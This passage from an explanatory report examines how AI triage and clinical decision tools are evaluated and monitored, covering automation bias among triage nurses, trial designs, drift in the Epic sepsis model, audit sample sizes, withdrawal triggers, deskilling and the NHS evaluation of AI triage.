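Taylor and colleagues compared nurses who usually agreed with the tool with nurses who often disagreed. The high-agreement nurses generally did better than the tool alone, while the low-agreement nurses always did worse. Frequent agreement is therefore not necessarily a sign of automation bias. A nurse who accepted every suggestion would have matched the tool exactly, so the high-agreement nurses who beat it must have rejected some of its mistakes.

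In an invented example, three nurses each see 500 triage suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and any nurse who overrides a wrong suggestion enters the right level.

| Nurse | Wrong suggestions overridden | Correct suggestions overridden | Agreement | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides selectively | 35 of 50 | 5 of 450 | 92% | 20 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 | 100% | 50 |
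| Overrides often | 10 of 50 | 90 of 450 | 80% | 130 |

If a manager suspected automation bias in every nurse who agreed with the system more than 90% of the time, they would flag both the best nurse in the table and the one who never checks the system's recommendations.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, which would have helped them see when the tool was right. The finding therefore does not show that agreeing with the tool made nurses better. It also does not rule out automation bias within the group, since even the first nurse in the example accepts 15 wrong levels.

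### Results for different groups of patients

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a short companion paper, used data from the same three departments. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 among white patients. If so, the tool helped most in the group where nurses had been missing more of these cases. This second-hand account gives no starting rates or margins of error, so the figures are provisional.

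The study had no group in which the tool assigned levels without a nurse, so it could not establish AI CERTs' further claim that the nurses' review of the tool's suggestions reduced automation bias.

Beckman Coulter, the diagnostics company that makes and sells TriageGO, employed three of the seven authors, and two of those three led the data analysis. Hinson and colleagues state that no research grant funded the study and that everyone worked on it as part of their job, so the company contributed through salaries. The results may still be right, but the company's involvement is a good reason to want the study repeated by people with no stake in the product. The before-and-after design left the researchers many choices, such as which differences to adjust for, and each can move the result a little.

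### Randomised and staged designs

Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found that 8 of 20 studies of emergency tools tested a system live or prospectively, while 7 relied only on old records. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of critical illness in adults and found a high AUC of 0.874, but concluded that this does not establish better outcomes for patients or readiness for clinical use. They also used a model, not observed patients, to project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more needless escalations.

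Random assignment would remove the problem of seasons, because patients with and without the tool would arrive in the same months. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports such a comparison at a public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with software from the Polish company Infermedica, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester scale. Average waits were 15, 25 and 35 minutes respectively, and complication rates were 4.4%, 7.2% and 10.3%. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica's software than with the Manchester scale.

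These results would be remarkable, but the paper has too many unexplained features for a hospital to rely on them. It describes the study as both randomised and observational. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, and waived patients' consent on the grounds that there was no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard was a three-colour scale, and nurses used three other systems for the study.

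The Manchester group also had more "poor risk" patients than the Infermedica group (20.0% compared with 9.9%), although Boğa applied the same definition, based on vital signs and symptoms, to everyone. Randomly assigning 6,000 patients to each group would almost never produce such a gap by chance. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, or the triage method influenced the rating. Patients could meet the definition by having severely impaired vital signs, even though Boğa had excluded patients with unstable vital signs.

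The number of deaths is even harder to explain. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47. An interval that narrow requires roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and nearly 400 in the Manchester group. These deaths would all have occurred in one emergency department within 23 days, among patients who did not need immediate lifesaving treatment on arrival. The error rates are also hard to explain. Two physicians reviewed 300 cases per group, but 0.93% of 300 is 2.8 patients, which is not a whole number.

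The MASAI trial in Sweden provides much better evidence, though for breast screening. Software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The early results on detection and workload, described above, could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed, because missed cancers take time to emerge.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The study counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds in women whom the screening had cleared.

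| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the rate of interval cancers with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher than in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts (82 with AI support, 93 without). But a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 18%.

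The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but the gain comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. At the detection rates given earlier (6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000), sensitivity would have risen to about 78% (6.4 out of 8.16 per 1,000) even if the number of interval cancers had not changed. Doctors would otherwise have found some of the additional cancers later. Others might never have harmed the woman, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish the two groups.

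The trial is especially useful for studying automation bias because it measured the software and radiologists as one system. If a low risk score made the single reader less careful, the cancers she missed would appear among the interval cancers.

A triage trial can't copy this design exactly, because patients in a waiting room share a queue. If a department used the tool for every second patient, the patients it moved forward would delay the others, so the tool would appear to shorten waits even if the department's average wait stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole departments, or whole weeks within a department, to work with or without the tool.

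In a staged rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, departments adopt the tool in a random order. For example, 12 departments might start in four groups of three, one group each quarter. In January, evaluators can compare departments that already have the tool with those still waiting for it during the same flu season. Every department eventually gets the tool, which may persuade managers to take part. But 12 departments provide much less information than one would expect from their thousands of patients, since patients in the same department share its staff and working habits.

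### When the tool changes the outcomes

Even a well-designed trial has to measure outcomes, and a triage tool is meant to change them, which can make the tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would need intensive care if they waited, and misses another 20 who would also need it. Its true sensitivity is 100 out of 120, or 83%. If prompt treatment spares 30 of those 100 patients from intensive care, the records count them as false alarms. The measured sensitivity is then 70 out of 90, or 78%.

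Clinical decisions can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. A doctor may admit a borderline patient to intensive care partly because the screen showed level 2, and the admission then counts as evidence that level 2 was correct. Patients rated less urgent tend to have fewer tests, so staff are less likely to discover what the tool missed. All three effects may have influenced the rise from 78.8% to 83.1% in the TriageGO study, and nobody can tell whether together they made it larger or smaller.

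One remedy is to have clinicians judge the correct triage level from what staff knew when the patient arrived, without seeing the tool's suggestion or what happened later. Another is to keep hiding the tool's output for a small random share of patients. This allows a fair comparison between triage with and without the tool, but it becomes hard to justify once a hospital believes that the tool saves lives.

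Measurements can also miss what happens to patients after they leave the system. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. If a nurse gave a man level 4, a doctor sent him home and he collapsed two days later, the study would have recorded a short, uneventful visit. A general practice whose software directs someone to a pharmacy may never hear of a later hospital admission. Insurers have the least information, since most patients whose requests they refuse never appeal.

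### Drift and the Epic sepsis model

A tool that worked well at launch can become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the patients, the records or clinical practice have changed. This is called drift. For example, a new virus may bring in people with unfamiliar combinations of symptoms, a hospital may adopt a new list of presenting complaints that the software only partly recognises, or a new clinic nearby may take the mild cases.

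The University of Michigan's hospital encountered drift in a model it used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was producing false alerts.

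The model's best-known failure appeared in records from before the pandemic, so drift does not explain it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021), cited earlier, tested the model on about 38,500 stays at the same hospital. The model missed most cases of sepsis, and its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

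In 2022 Epic revised its sepsis model and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it, the health news site STAT reported. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how the original model's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about the level of chance when the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had started to act. The model had apparently been relying on tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have credited the model with identifying patients its doctors already suspected had sepsis.

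Hospitals can check for drift by comparing the number of outcomes a model predicts with the number that occur. If a tool gives 2,000 patients an average risk of 3%, about 60 of them should become critically ill. Chance would rarely move that count by more than 15, so 90 cases would mean that the predicted risks are now too low. The AUC might not change if the model still ranked patients correctly, but some patients would now have a predicted risk below the threshold when their real risk is above it. Developers can often correct this by rescaling the predictions, without rebuilding the model.

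Few projects plan to check a system once it is in use. Saleem and colleagues list weak plans for monitoring drift as one of the persistent barriers in emergency medicine. For example, they found no plan for updating a fall-prediction model at a hospital in Wisconsin. Another model, used in 12 hospitals, kept an AUC of 0.85 in live use but had problems with the accuracy of its risk estimates.

### A monitoring plan

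A service needs several measures because no single one can reveal all of these faults. The example plan below combines them. It would suit an emergency department, or an insurer if refusals replaced low urgency levels.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by each reviewer, split into right and wrong | Deference, or rejection of good advice | Few overrides may mean good advice |
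| Time from the advice appearing to the decision | Acceptance without reading | Easy cases are quick too |
| Random audit of low-urgency or refused cases | Errors that nobody reported | Some patients can't be traced |
| The same results for each group of patients | Errors concentrated in one group | Small groups give wide margins |
| Predicted against actual outcomes | Drift | Good care lowers the count |
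| Incident reports | Unforeseen kinds of failure | Most errors go unreported |

The first measure requires someone to establish the right answer in a sample of cases. Without that, the department would know only the agreement rates in the three-nurse example, not the errors. The sample will usually be too small to judge one nurse firmly, so it is mainly useful for starting a conversation with her or finding a shift where everyone struggles.

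The time reviewers spend on each case is easy to collect because the computer already records it. If the median is a few seconds, reviewers cannot be reading the cases, as was alleged about refusals at Cigna. A longer median is weaker evidence that they are reading, since a case may have been open on the screen while the reviewer answered the phone.

*AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that a model developed mainly on younger people or speakers of the majority language may give too low a priority to patients who describe their symptoms differently. This is a reason to break results down by age, ethnicity, language and access to digital services.

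Incident reports depend on someone noticing an error. A nurse who wrongly accepts a suggested triage level of 4 may never learn what happened to the patient, so a month without reports is weak evidence of safety. But a single report can reveal a fault that no statistic was designed to detect, such as a portal that drops the second page of every fax.

### How many cases to audit

The random audit is the only one of these measures that can find unreported misses at a known rate. An auditor takes a random sample of patients whom the tool and the nurse rated as low-urgency, then checks hospital records or phones them a week later. If a share p of all such patients are misses, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit is the one at which this chance equals 5%:

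(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If the auditor finds no misses in 600 cases, the department can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.5% (p = 3 / 600). The limit rises quickly if the auditor finds misses.

| Misses found in 600 cases | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.05% |
| 3 | 1.3% |

An audit that finds no misses among 600 cases can still leave many missed patients undetected, because it shows only that the miss rate is probably below 0.5%. In the TriageGO study, nurses put 32,300 patients in levels 4 and 5 in the six months after the launch, and 0.5% of them is about 160 people. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases with no misses. A group that makes up 5% of patients would account for only about 30 of the 600 cases, and finding no misses among those 30 would show only that the group's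 miss rate is probably below 10%. The department would have to draw a separate sample for that group.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every miss in the sample. If she recognises only 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Patients she can't trace are a greater worry, since some may be unreachable because they are in another hospital or have died. If she traces 540 of the 600 and all are well, the remaining 60 could still include many misses.

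An insurer needs a smaller sample, because wrongful refusals are probably much more common than missed emergencies. Suppose outside clinicians re-examine 200 randomly chosen refusals, without seeing the software's finding, and disagree with 10. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5% to 9%. Because the sample includes refusals that nobody appealed, it would provide an error rate for all refusals, which appeal statistics cannot. The clinicians should also be able to request missing documents, or they would repeat any refusal that was based on an incomplete file.

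### Triggers for withdrawal

A hospital should decide before launch what results would make it suspend the tool. A more sensitive trigger causes more false alarms but takes a dangerous tool out of use sooner.

Suppose a department audits 200 low-urgency cases a month and considers a miss rate of 0.2% tolerable and 1% dangerous. It could suspend the tool after any month with two misses, or only after a month with three.

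| Suspend the tool if a month's audit finds | Chance of a false alarm within a year, at 0.2% | Chance of suspension within three months, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more misses | 53% | 93% |
| 3 or more misses | 9% | 69% |

Neither rule is satisfactory alone. The department could respond to two misses by immediately auditing another 400 cases, and suspend the tool only if the audit confirmed the problem. It should suspend the tool without any statistics after some events, such as an update that changes many patients' levels overnight.

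Suspending the tool is safe only if staff can work without it. The department needs to keep its old forms and training, and enough nurses who still triage well unaided.

### Loss of skill

Doctors may become worse at doing a task unaided after getting used to help with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

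The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it.

Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the centres' workload had also changed. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and tired doctors may find fewer growths. Doctors using the software found growths in 25.3% of patients, which was also a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Trials usually show that such software raises detection, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Like the TriageGO study, this one compared different patients in two periods without random assignment, but here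 that weakness may exaggerate harm instead of benefit.

A triage department can watch for the same effect if its nurses record a triage level before seeing the tool's suggestion, because the accuracy of those first answers tracks their unaided skill over time. A nurse who knows that a suggestion will follow may put less effort into her first answer, so the department should also schedule some shifts without the tool. Those shifts would give nurses practice and show whether the department could cope if the tool were suspended or the computers failed.

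### The evaluation of AI triage in the NHS

England is extending AI triage to general practice and the NHS App while most of these questions are still open. The publicly funded evaluation by RAND Europe and the University of Oxford is meant to inform that expansion. It is part of the work of their DECIDE centre (Digitally Enabled Care in Diverse Environments), which is unrelated to the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline.

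The researchers ask what counts as AI-enabled triage, why interest in it is growing, and which suppliers and products exist. They also ask how services use and monitor the tools now, how well the tools work, and what good triage would look like to patients, staff, suppliers and policymakers. Their last two questions matter most for safety: how practices can combine their own tools with triage in the NHS App without adding to inequality or risk, and what monitoring would help the NHS decide whether to adopt, continue or stop using an AI-enabled triage service.

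The rapid evaluation covers many products and pathways, and none of its published questions is about the miss rate. To measure it, someone would have to follow up patients whom a tool sent to a pharmacy or to self-care, using records from hospitals and the NHS 111 advice line. An audit of 600 such patients would be small compared with the 200,000 people NHS England expects to use the app's tool in its first year. The rollout starts in London, so patients elsewhere could serve as a comparison group for a time. The comparison would be fairer if the NHS chose the order of the remaining areas at random.
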